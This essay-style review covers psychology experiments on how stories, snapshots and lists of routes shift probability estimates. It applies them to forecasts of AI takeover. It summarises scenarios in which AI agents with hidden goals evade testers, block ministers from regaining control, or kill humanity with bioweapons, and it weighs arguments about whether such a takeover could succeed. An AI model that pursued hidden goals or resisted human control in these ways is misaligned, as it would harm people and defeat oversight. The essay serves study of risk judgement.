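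The rise in plausibility that Szpunar and Schacter found may not carry over to stories of AI takeover, although these are also emotional and people who follow the debate meet similar ones many times. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility because they feared that likelihood ratings for such specific events would all fall near the bottom of the scale, so the students may not have thought the encounters any more probable. The encounters were also set in the students' own lives. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) describe evidence that people believe more strongly in an imagined event when it is consistent with what they know about themselves, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about life after an AI takeover.

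### Imagining a different outcome

In several experiments in the 1980s, asking people to explain the opposite outcome as well reduced the effect of the first explanation. Hirt and Markman suspected that the second outcome did not need to be the opposite of the first, and tested this on 307 students.

The students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw how each had answered a test of whether they preferred risky or cautious actions. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the material showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-taking might make a better firefighter, others why it might make a worse one, and others why it might make no difference. Another group wrote two of these explanations in turn, and a control group did arithmetic. All the students then rated the true relationship between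 risk-taking and success from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

| Explanation the students wrote | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 8.24 |
| Risk-taking makes a worse firefighter | 5.87 |
| Risk-taking makes no difference | 8.10 |
| Risk-taking makes a better firefighter | 10.12 |
| Any two of the three | 8.24 to 8.93 |

Writing one explanation moved students' average rating by about two points in the direction explained, unless they explained why there was no relationship. Writing any second explanation moved the average back. When students gave reasons for their ratings, those who had written two explanations mentioned more possible relationships than those who had written one, and were as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had. Hirt and Markman conclude that considering one alternative prompts people to think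 of others.

The second explanation returned students to the control group's rating of 8.24, although the evidence they saw pointed to 7. It cancelled the effect of the first explanation but left in place their existing opinion that firefighters need to take risks, which may have been well founded or a stereotype. A reader who overestimated the danger from AI before reading a scenario would presumably still overestimate it after imagining a second ending.

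Considering a variation on the same ending can also reduce bias. Markman and Dyczewski summarise a later experiment in which students explained a win by one team in a football match and then explained a second result. Their estimates became less biased even when both results were wins for the same team, such as a narrow victory followed by a convincing one. For the handover story, that might mean picturing the agents keeping control by a much slimmer or much wider margin.

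Asking people for too many alternative outcomes can make them surer of the one they were given. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), described in the same review, told people how a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas had ended and asked them for either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Listing two was easy, and the actual result then seemed less inevitable. Listing ten was hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives, so the result seemed more inevitable. The experiment concerned a past event, but a reader who struggles to list ten ways the ministers could win may likewise become surer that they would lose.

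### The same evidence, told as a story

Turning a report into a story usually changes the content too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the story form. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, kept the content fixed. They had 130 college students act as jurors and listen to a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. The students then chose between murder and not guilty by reason of self-defence.

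Pennington and Hastie varied only the order of the statements within each side's case. Story order followed the sequence of the events. Witness order followed the sequence of testimony at the original trial, which jumbled the events. The prosecution always went first. The table gives the share of students who voted to convict.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
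| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution's evidence was arranged as a story than when only the defence's was. All the students heard the same 100 statements, so the order must have swayed at least one of those groups. When both sides used the same order, conviction rates were close, at 59% and 63%, so two stories roughly cancelled out. With about 32 students in each group, the smaller differences are uncertain.

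Pennington and Hastie explain the result with their *story model*, in which jurors turn the evidence into a causal account of what happened, filling gaps from their general knowledge, and then choose the verdict that best fits it. In earlier interviews, Pennington and Hastie had found that jurors who reached different verdicts had constructed different stories. Those jurors could have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it. The experiment on order counts against this, because making a story easier to construct changed the verdict.

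In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, the psychologists Hastie and Pennington say jurors are more confident in a story when it accounts for the evidence, has no missing parts or contradictions, resembles events they know about, and has no convincing rival. They warn that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each inference. A reader of the handover story could make the same mistake by noticing how naturally the agents' resistance follows from their hidden goals, without asking what evidence there is that testers would miss such goals.

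Students who heard two well-ordered stories were surer of their verdicts than students who heard one story or none, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and the result fits this list poorly. If a rival story weakens confidence, these students should have been the least sure. This finding suggests that readers who see two AI futures side by side, each told as a story, could become more confident in their judgement without becoming more accurate.

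Unlike a forecast, a trial concerns past events that witnesses have testified to, and the students chose a verdict rather than estimating a probability. Still, the experiment gives a reason to expect readers to judge the same claims about AI somewhat differently when they are arranged chronologically than when they are arranged by topic, with one chapter on capabilities and another on regulation. The topical report leaves readers to work out how one claim leads to another.

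### What people remember the next day

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people either a statistic summarizing many cases or a story about a single case, and measured their beliefs immediately and a day later. Over that day, the average effect of statistics on beliefs shrank by 73%, and that of stories by 32%.

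In their 2022 working paper, Graeber and colleagues report that statistics about products at first moved beliefs by about 20 percentage points, and stories about products by about 18. A day later, the effect had fallen to about 5 points for statistics and 12 for stories. They attribute the difference to memory, because people recalled the stories more easily.

Someone who weighs a statistic and an anecdote sensibly one day may rely mostly on the anecdote the next. This makes their judgment less accurate whenever the statistic is the better evidence, as a summary of many cases usually is. The comparison with AI forecasts is loose, because an invented scenario doesn't describe something that happened and an author's probability doesn't summarize past cases. If the comparison holds, though, a reader who learns that the handover story has a 3% chance may remember the blocked ministers long after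 forgetting the number.

In an experiment by Craig Anderson (1983), cited by Markman and Dyczewski, people who had been asked to explain a theory were still more confident in it a week later. ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026) reports a study by Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann in which false claims kept influencing people after the researchers had clearly disproved them, especially when the claims came in an emotional narrative.

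### Two recent experiments on stories about the future

Two studies from 2026 more closely resemble reading a scenario. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), American parents each read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. A third of the parents were assigned to read a factual report. The rest were assigned AI-written letters presented as coming from either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child, with the child's name and other details.

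In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some participants wrote a story with an AI system's help. They answered questions about their lives, and the system wrote an opening scene that they continued for six or seven minutes, with suggestions as they typed. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to research training grants. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Other participants read an expert's story or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

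The table compares the personal stories with the factual report in the climate study and with the expert's story in the other two experiments. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured changes in units of standard deviation (SD), which reflects how much people's answers vary. A rise of 0.36 SD would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 64th percentile.

| Measure | Climate letters | Science funding | Satellite attack |
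|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood | Good future down by 0.42 points (stranger) and 0.30 (child) out of 7; no clear change for the bad one | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
| Closeness | No clear change | Up 0.36 SD | Up 0.38 SD |
| Worry | No clear change in fear | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
| Policy support | No clear change | Up 0.16 SD | Up 0.54 SD |

Parents who read the letters reported more empathy with people living in 2050 and rated the good future as better and the bad one as worse, but they were no more willing to give their 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

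The fall in the good future's likelihood rating conflicts with the simple idea that picturing an event makes it seem likelier. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that presenting contrasting futures together may have made the good one look harder to reach. But the parents who read the report also saw both futures, so the contrast alone cannot explain the difference. Possibly the letters contained more detail and parents were judging whether the future would unfold exactly as described. A lower rating would then be correct, although the bad future was just as detailed and its rating did not clearly fall.

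Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, as they had planned. Of these, 659 were assigned the report, 515 the stranger's letters and 480 the child's letters. If the groups started out about equal in size, roughly four in five parents assigned the report opened both futures, compared with about three in five of those assigned letters. The parents who continued with the letters may have differed from those who stopped, and the researchers had not planned the analysis of likelihood in advance. The result is therefore weak evidence that letters lower expectations, but it shows that a vivid story does not always raise them.

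*The As-If Machine* provides stronger evidence, but about how close a risk feels rather than how likely it seems. It asked, for example, whether people could clearly imagine the effects on themselves and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. Some psychologists would count unlikelihood as a form of distance, but Calderon and colleagues (2020) advise against this until there is better evidence. According to FORRT's *Seeing the forest when entry is unlikely*, they repeated two experiments behind the idea with 115 and 120 people, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals, and found no effect. Participants in *The As-If Machine* may have come to care more about a satellite attack without thinking it any more likely.

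Some of them also learned something. One wrote that, while working through an imagined evening, they realised how much of what they used depended on satellites. Understanding the consequences better is a sound reason to support protection, even if an attack is no more likely than before. In the science-funding experiment, the stories raised closeness by 0.55 SD among people who knew little about the subject and by 0.16 SD among the rest. They raised policy support only in the first group. Few people know much about how governments might lose control of AI, so a story on that subject could have a large effect too. However, the system combined a personal story, an opening scene and the act of writing, and Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test which of these mattered. People who only read a published scenario might respond less.

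Specific details helped some participants and put others off. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked what had worked and what hadn't, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme in both sets of answers. Some people said it made the problem feel real. Others called it far too long, or accepted the wait but doubted that funding cuts would cause it. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Policy support still rose more in that experiment than in the first, but the people who complained may not have been the ones whose views changed.

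A date in an AI scenario can lead readers to doubt that scenario, or to doubt the other routes to AI control as well. A reader who thinks governments could not hand over as much to AI agents by 2030 as the handover story describes has good reason to doubt that story, but not the other routes.

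## How readers judge an outcome described without a path

A reader who doubts one dated story still has to decide how likely its ending is by any route, which is what readers judge in a snapshot. Because the snapshot covers every route, the imaginary reader gives it 8% and the handover story only 3%. But a snapshot has no events between today and the outcome for readers to picture, so they have to think of the routes themselves or judge without them.

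Public claims about AI often give an outcome without a path to it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, sets that figure beside one from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in wars and bioweapon releases. The numbers are hard to compare because Hubinger's covers one outcome over ten years and Shlegeris's covers several over one year. Wennerberg thought that Hubinger had announced extinction like a fun fact and that Shlegeris had buried his claim in dry qualifiers, and preferred a protest group's posters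 reading "AI will kill us all".

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, suggested that people judge the likelihood of a one-off event with no useful track record by trying to construct a story that leads to it from the present. They judge the event very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if one comes easily or is especially compelling. Two readers of a scenario that gives only the outcome could then disagree widely because only one of them has already heard of a way it could happen.

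*Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, describes two experiments that fit this account. Mock jurors read about a murder defendant who claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. They gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. "All other ways" is also an unlikely possibility with no examples, so readers may give it too little weight.

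### Imagining the outcome or the reasons for it

An outcome described without a path could still raise readers' estimates if imagining the outcome were enough. Carroll's election experiment suggested it might be, since students who also explained a victory gave the same forecasts as students who only imagined it. *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events* (Levi and Pryor, 1987) separated the two tasks more deliberately. Before a 1984 presidential debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, Levi and Pryor had people imagine one candidate winning, with or without reasons why he might. Estimates changed only when people imagined reasons.

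The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Somebody who pictures election night in any detail may think of the states Carter carried and why they voted for him, so Carroll's students could have imagined reasons without being asked. Picturing a debate victory is less likely to bring reasons to mind, because the picture consists mostly of commentators declaring a winner. If imagining reasons is what makes an outcome seem more likely, describing an outcome without a path will change people's judgments only as far as it prompts them to think of one. "No government can take that control back" might prompt a reader to wonder how that happened, whereas "AI will kill us all" is easy to repeat without wondering how it would happen.

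Neither experiment shows which estimates were better. People who invent reasons on request gain no new evidence about the debate, and they would also have found reasons for a Mondale win if asked to imagine one. Readers of an AI snapshot differ slightly, because many have never considered any route to the outcome, so the first one they think of may be new information to them.

### Starting from an assumed outcome

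Some exercises ask people to take an outcome as given and work backwards. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington tested this in *Back to the Future* (1989). They asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave longer explanations for events they took as certain, with a higher proportion of specific happenings and fewer general conditions. Whether the event was past or future had little effect once certainty was held constant.

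A snapshot that opens "It is the end of 2035" therefore depends on readers accepting, for a few minutes, that AI systems are in control, rather than on its tense. However, *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* reports that the time from which people looked at an event affected the kind of reason they gave for it, specifically how lasting they thought its causes were. One of its two studies used imagined successes and failures, and the other used real exam results.

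The psychologist Gary Klein built the *premortem* on this idea. Before a project starts, the team assumes that it has failed badly, and each member spends a few minutes writing down why. Klein wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. That claim goes beyond the 1989 experiments, in which Mitchell and colleagues counted and classified reasons but did not score them as right or wrong. Their results show that certainty produces more reasons, and more concrete ones, but not that the reasons are better.

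In a 2010 experiment by Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people reviewed a plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in the ordinary way or listed its pros and cons, which amounts to thinking it more likely to fail. But nobody knew how confident the reviewers should have been, and explaining an outcome tends to make it seem more likely whether or not it is. People make a related mistake about past events when they assume that an outcome they can easily explain was always likely.

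A premortem helps planners because they usually start out too confident, so making failure seem more likely tends to correct their estimates. Some readers of AI scenarios start out too calm and others too frightened, so the same push could help some and mislead others. Readers could get a longer list of routes without the push by writing down their estimate first, assuming the outcome while they look for routes, and dropping that assumption before they judge each one. In the running example, a reader who does this might think of the coup and the slow drift unaided, but the exercise wouldn't help them decide whether the coup's probability is 2% or 0.2%.

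### The same use of AI, with and without its failure

A recent survey came close to testing what readers fill in when a scenario leaves something out. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, questioned 960 people in the United States about 24 short scenarios involving an invented chatbot called Waso. Half the versions described only a use of the chatbot, such as asking for a nut-free recipe because a dinner guest has an allergy. The others added what went wrong, such as the recipe including a cereal that contains nuts. Each person read one version of one scenario, and about 20 people read each version.

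| | Use case alone | Use case with its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that people judged | One they thought of themselves | The one in the text |
| Question about the failure | How likely is it in a real-world scenario like this? | How likely is this scenario "or something similar" in the real world? |
| Question about a consequence | How likely, assuming the failure happens? | How likely, with no assumption stated |

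People in both groups mostly thought the failures likely, but comparing their ratings can't measure the effect of format, because the groups answered different questions. Someone who believes that chatbots get 2% of nut-free recipes wrong should rate that mistake "very unlikely" when a person requests a recipe. The same person should say it is "very likely" that something like it happens in the real world, because a million requests would produce 20,000 bad recipes. The two groups also judged different failures, and people who choose their own presumably name one that comes easily to mind. Li and colleagues did not test the difference between the two versions' ratings.

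Their results are more informative about which failures people think of. Among people who saw only a use of Waso, 27.8% mentioned poor-quality output and 26.7% mentioned invented facts, but very few mentioned deliberate misuse. Among people who read about a failure, the ones caused by how people use AI tended to get the highest ratings. Everyone who read that students in a class had used Waso to write their essays called it very likely. So people often left out failures that others found highly believable. The study's design may explain part of this gap, since most scenarios cast the participant as Waso's user, and few people picture themselves as the culprit.

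Adding the failure did not always change what people feared. In the recipe scenario, injury was a common worry in both versions, because the allergy had already suggested it. In another scenario, a student used Waso to summarise reading for homework. 15 people who were told only this expected trouble at school, while people who were also told that Waso had replied with gibberish most often mentioned wasted time. A detail in the middle of a story seems to matter most when readers would not have guessed it.

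An earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people thought most risks from chatbots unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect that their own participants gave higher ratings because scenarios make risks relatable. They may be right, but the two surveys used different people and different questions. Li and colleagues also drew many of their scenarios from real incidents, so the high ratings may have been accurate. A use case also describes the start of a story without its end, unlike a snapshot of AI control, which describes only the end.

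### Expecting defeat without knowing the moves

Some writers on AI risk think a missing path hardly matters. Yudkowsky gave the reasoning in an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He cannot predict Garry Kasparov's next move against a weaker grandmaster, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor getting a ride to the airport from a friend may be unable to guess a single turn and still be sure of arriving. The visitor only needs to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, knows the city and can plan the trip.

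Applied to AI, the argument is that a system that seeks control, plans much better than people and understands the world well enough will probably get control, by some route that nobody has named. It also implies that people should not expect to name the route, just as a weaker chess player cannot list a grandmaster's winning moves in advance. A human author invents the method in any scenario, so a far more capable system would probably have a better one. Yudkowsky compares people to eleventh-century builders who receive the design of an air conditioner. They could follow every instruction and still be surprised by the cold air, because they do not know the physics that produces it.

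If that is right, readers should conclude little from their own failure to imagine a route. A failed search is stronger evidence when the searcher was more likely to find a route if one existed. Suppose an expert would find a workable route 80% of the time if one existed, and would wrongly think they had found one 10% of the time if none did. If the expert starts out thinking a route is 50% likely to exist and then finds nothing, that estimate should drop to about 18%. For a lay reader who starts at the same 50% but would find a real route only 10% of the time and wrongly think they had found one 5% of the time, it should drop only to about 49%. The chess argument implies that human experts' failure to find a route would also be weak evidence when the opponent is much smarter than they are.

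The argument depends on the weaker side having no large advantage elsewhere. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated about 1,100, describes playing the chess program Stockfish after removing some of its pieces. Their ratings imply that titotal would win about one game in 1.3 million with equal pieces.

| Piece or pieces Stockfish lacked | titotal's approximate win rate |
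|---|---|
| Rook | 2% |
| Two bishops | 50% |
| Queen | 90% |

Titotal beat Stockfish, which played without its queen, by avoiding blunders and trading pieces until the extra queen decided the game. The essay applies this to an AI that people discover early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers and faces every army in the world. Titotal admits that an advantage equivalent to a queen in a real conflict would have to be far greater than having 30% more people, because secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. A commenter objects that a capable AI would stay hidden until it had made sure of winning, so finding it early is itself a contest of intelligence.

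*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* also uses chess, but to make the opposite point. Stockfish does not understand every position better than every human, yet its rating is more than 800 points above the highest rating any person has reached. Another program, Komodo, beat grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after giving up two pawns. So great skill can make up for two pawns against one of the world's best players, but not for a queen against an amateur. In the handover story, governments in effect give away pieces before any fight begins. A snapshot leaves out how many pieces people had left.

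### The part that scenarios hurry through

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) argues that the chess comparison hides the hardest part of an extinction scenario. Kaveh grants that machines could surpass people at nearly everything, but objects that scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to how such machines might arise with the wrong goals and only two or three vague paragraphs to how they would kill everyone. Moving a chess piece takes no time or fuel, but a machine civilisation needs factories, and hauling material around the globe to build them takes a long time, however clever the planner. A worldwide attack also needs preparation on a scale that somebody would notice.

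Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills everyone in 2030. In the passage Wennerberg quotes, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the few survivors. The passage does not explain how the spray reaches billions of people at almost the same moment, or how nearly everyone becomes infected without any laboratory identifying the cause. Earlier parts of the story could explain some of this, since the killing follows a long build-up of factories and robots.

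Some of the writers Kaveh criticises have addressed the question. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devoted a chapter, "We'd Lose", to it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists among the chapter's topics how an AI could threaten people from inside a computer, and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological lead.

Both sides can be right about different questions. If an AI already has enough resources to win, the chess argument applies, and a path only illustrates one way it might win. Readers who accept that premise should not raise their estimates because the path is vivid. But skill guarantees a win only when a win is possible. Even Kasparov or Stockfish cannot checkmate a lone king with just a king and a bishop. When people disagree about whether an AI could win from its position, a path can help settle the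 question, just as a single legal sequence of moves ending in checkmate proves that checkmate is possible.

To count as that kind of proof, an extinction scenario would need steps with details that outsiders could check, such as how many tonnes of material the AI needs, how long shipping takes and how many people would have to fail to notice. "The AI releases a dozen weapons" states that a step succeeded but gives readers no way to test it. Authors have a good reason to leave out a working plan for mass murder, so its absence does not show that they tried to write one and failed.

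Kaveh's objection applies to more than any single published path, because transport, time and secrecy would hamper nearly every plan to kill everyone quickly. It is weaker against a loss of control, since decisions could drift slowly to obedient machines without secret shipments or a synchronised attack. Suppose the imaginary reader gives AI control a probability of 8%, and thinks that extinction could happen only after AI control and would follow it a quarter of the time, which makes the probability of extinction 2%. If Kaveh persuades the reader to cut the quarter to a twentieth, extinction falls to 0.4%, but AI control can stay at 8%.

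## What listing the routes to an outcome does to estimates

Readers of a snapshot have to think of the routes to its outcome themselves, and some will think of none. An author can help by *unpacking* the outcome, which means replacing a general description with a list of specific ways it could occur. "AI control by the end of 2035" might become "AI control by the end of 2035 through a handover that ministers cannot reverse, a coup, a slow drift of decisions to machines, or any other route". Both phrases cover the same 80 futures in the running example, so a reader who had already thought of every route should give them the same probability. In experiments, people often give them different probabilities. Whether the estimate goes up or down depends on which routes the author names and whether each comes with a number.

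### Support for a description

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. On this account, a person choosing between two possibilities weighs the evidence that each description brings to mind. Tversky and Koehler call the strength of that evidence *support*, written s, and express the judgement as

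judged P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose that, for the imaginary reader, "AI control by 2035" has 8 points of support and "no AI control by 2035" has 92. The judged probability of AI control is 8 / (8 + 92), or 8%. Support has no unit, so doubling both numbers would not change this probability. If a list of routes brings more evidence to mind and raises the 8 points to 12, the probability becomes 12 / (12 + 92), or 11.5%. The author could also unpack the opposite outcome by writing that testers might catch the agents' goals, ministers might cut the power, or governments might refuse to hand anything over. The table assumes that unpacking either description adds half to its support.

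| What the author unpacks | Support for AI control | Support for no AI control | Judged probability of AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 92 | 8% |
| AI control | 12 | 92 | 11.5% |
| No AI control | 8 | 138 | 5.5% |
| Both | 12 | 138 | 8% |

The event is the same in all four rows. Tversky and Koehler confirmed both effects in experiments, where estimates rose when the possibility in question was unpacked and fell when its alternative was unpacked. A scenario with five pages on how people lose control of AI and one line on how they keep it might therefore raise readers' estimates of losing control, even if it tells them nothing new.

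Tversky and Koehler also found that when there are only two possibilities, people's estimates for them add up to about 100%. With more than two, the estimates tend to add up to more. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians brief clinical descriptions, and the physicians' estimates for four mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 164%.

The formula shows how the estimates could total 164%. Suppose each of the four outcomes has a support of 1. Anyone judging one outcome compares it with the other three lumped together, which should have a support of 3, so each outcome should get 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. A total of 164% means an average of 41%, which requires the lump to have a support of only about 1.4. The three outcomes would then have less than half the support they should have, because they are not listed separately. Brenner and Koehler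 model this by splitting the support for a hypothesis into the contributions of its separate parts.

Experienced auditors at large international accounting firms showed a similar effect in an experiment. Unpacking one hypothesis about a client into four parts more than doubled how likely they judged it to be. Forecasters have also given sets of scenarios probabilities that add up to more than 100%. At least one estimate in such a set must be too high, but the total does not show which. The auditors' result does not show that their higher estimates were wrong, because the longer description may have reminded them of something they should have considered.

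Another explanation of the excess, which does not depend on support theory, is that people reason about probability correctly but make random errors along the way. An estimate that ought to be 2% can be too low by only two points but too high by much more, so random errors tend to push small estimates up. If the estimates for ten unlikely routes each rise by one point, the total rises by ten. On this view, a long list of unlikely routes to AI takeover would inflate the total even if the reader already knew every route.

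Tversky and Koehler found a smaller excess when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. That is another reason to ask readers of AI scenarios how many of 1,000 possible futures would include an outcome, though this would probably only reduce the error.

### What people put in the catch-all branch

Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when routes are missing from one. Students estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a car failing to start belonged to each branch of a diagram, including one for "all other problems". Some students saw six named branches and others saw only three. The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

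*Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same three researchers, gives the figures. If the students given the shortened tree had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added to the catch-all everything that the students with the full tree assigned to those branches.

| Cause of the delay | Full tree (93 students) | Three branches removed (29 students) | The other three removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
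| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *Consistent figure for "all other"* | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The students who did not see the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief should have added 39 percentage points to the catch-all, but they added about 6. The other group should have added 53 points but added about 15. Most of the missing probability went to the branches that remained, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% in the first group.

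Experts did only somewhat better than students. Garage mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience put 21.5% into the catch-all, when 44.1% would have been consistent. They moved about 41% of the missing probability into the catch-all, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics.

These students and mechanics had to make their figures add up to 100, so the experiment could not show whether a shorter tree changes the overall judged chance that a car fails to start. In a second study that tested this, people who saw a shortened tree judged that failure less likely.

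Suppose the AI tree omitted the coup and the slow drift, which together have a probability of 3%. The catch-all should then rise from 2% to 5%. If readers moved only the same share of the missing probability as the students did, the catch-all would rise to between 2.5% and 2.8%. If the rest disappeared, the total would fall from 8% to between 5.5% and 5.8%. Growiec and Prettner's tree, which has no catch-all branch, might lower readers' totals in this way.

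Estimates also depend on how an author divides the tree. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to a set of car problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Adding detail within a branch made little difference. At that rate, splitting the coup into "a coup by generals" and "a coup by company executives" could raise its total share from 2% to 2.6%, while adding a paragraph of description under "coup" might leave it at 2%.

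Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to a fault tree's catch-all category. The first is availability, meaning that the missing causes do not come to mind. The second is ambiguity, since people may be unsure where a cause belongs and count a dead starter motor as a battery problem. The third is credibility, or trust in whoever drew the tree, which Russo and Kolzow tested by varying how believable their cover story was.

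If credibility explains part of the shortfall, that part may be sensible. A driver who sees three branches drawn by an expert has some reason to think the expert left out only minor causes. Readers of an AI scenario could reason the same way about a well-known researcher, but the researcher may have left out a route because it was hard to write about or because nobody had thought of it. Slovic and colleagues cite a nuclear accident that happened by a route nobody had thought of. A reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their control cables ran close together, and one fire damaged all five.

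The car experiment measured consistency between groups, not accuracy, because nobody compared the estimates with repair records. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 41% of failures to the battery, compared with the students' 26%.

### Unpacking the catch-all itself

Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied a catch-all branch used in searches for lost hikers and hunters, where misjudging it can be fatal. Planners divide a map into segments and estimate the chance that the person is in each. They give the remaining probability to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. According to Hill, long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person has left the search area and the planners have not extended it soon enough.

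Hill gave 32 trained planners an invented case about a missing deer hunter. They first estimated the chances that he was inside and outside the search area. Half then judged five segments inside the area, while the other half judged five specific ways he could have left it. All of them then repeated their first estimates. The average estimated chance that he was outside the area rose from 19% to 22% among planners who had considered the ways out, and fell from 16% to 14% among those who had considered the segments.

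The shift was small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised the estimate they had unpacked. Hill found no sign that experience protected them. Still, small differences in the probability given to a catch-all branch can grow as evidence comes in. Suppose a team would find the hunter 80% of the time if he were in the area, and it searches the whole area without success. A team that began with 5% on the rest of the world should now put 21% on it, while one that began with 20% should put 56% on it and would have good reason to look elsewhere.

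If evidence ruled out the named routes to AI control (the handover, the coup and the drift), 940 of the 1,000 futures would remain. A reader whose catch-all branch holds 20 of them would then put the chance of AI control at 2.1%, and a reader whose catch-all holds 50 would put it at 5.3%.

### Examples that lower the estimate

Listing routes does not always raise an estimate. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes an earlier study in which students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" was less likely than death from "a natural cause". Both phrases cover every natural cause, so the two probabilities are equal.

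In their own experiment, 162 students in Britain and the United States judged short problems. In one, Sarah is a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and the students estimated how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Some students saw only that general question. For others, the question included an example, either typical ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or atypical ("horses or some other types of pets"). Two more groups answered the general question after studying a word list that contained the example, supposedly for a memory test.

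| Version of the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| General description only | 56.2 |
| Typical example in the question | 57.3 |
| Untypical example in the question | 44.6 |
| Typical example in an earlier word list | 55.1 |
| Untypical example in an earlier word list | 55.0 |

Only the atypical example in the question made a clear difference, lowering the estimate by almost 12 points. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people normally read a category as its typical members. Someone who reads "hates some types of pets" already thinks of spiders, so mentioning tarantulas adds nothing. Mentioning horses makes people judge a weak example along with the strong ones, and their estimate seems to be closer to an average than a sum. The word list reminded other students of horses but didn't make horses part of what they judged, and their estimates hardly changed.

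Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues later reported the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. Listing typical examples did not change estimates, while listing atypical ones lowered them. They concluded that support theory in its existing form could not explain this. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that the theory might still hold if people sometimes average the support for the examples instead of adding it up.

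Other research they describe asked people about Linda, the character from the conjunction experiments. People judged "journalist" better supported than "journalist or realtor", although adding an alternative can never make a description less probable. As in the original experiments, participants seem to have judged how well the whole phrase fitted her.

Tversky and Koehler's result and this one can both be true if lists raise estimates mainly by supplying strong possibilities that people have missed. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite a problem about how likely a trial was not to end in a guilty verdict. People gave higher estimates when the question mentioned "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", perhaps because they had forgotten that juries can fail to agree.

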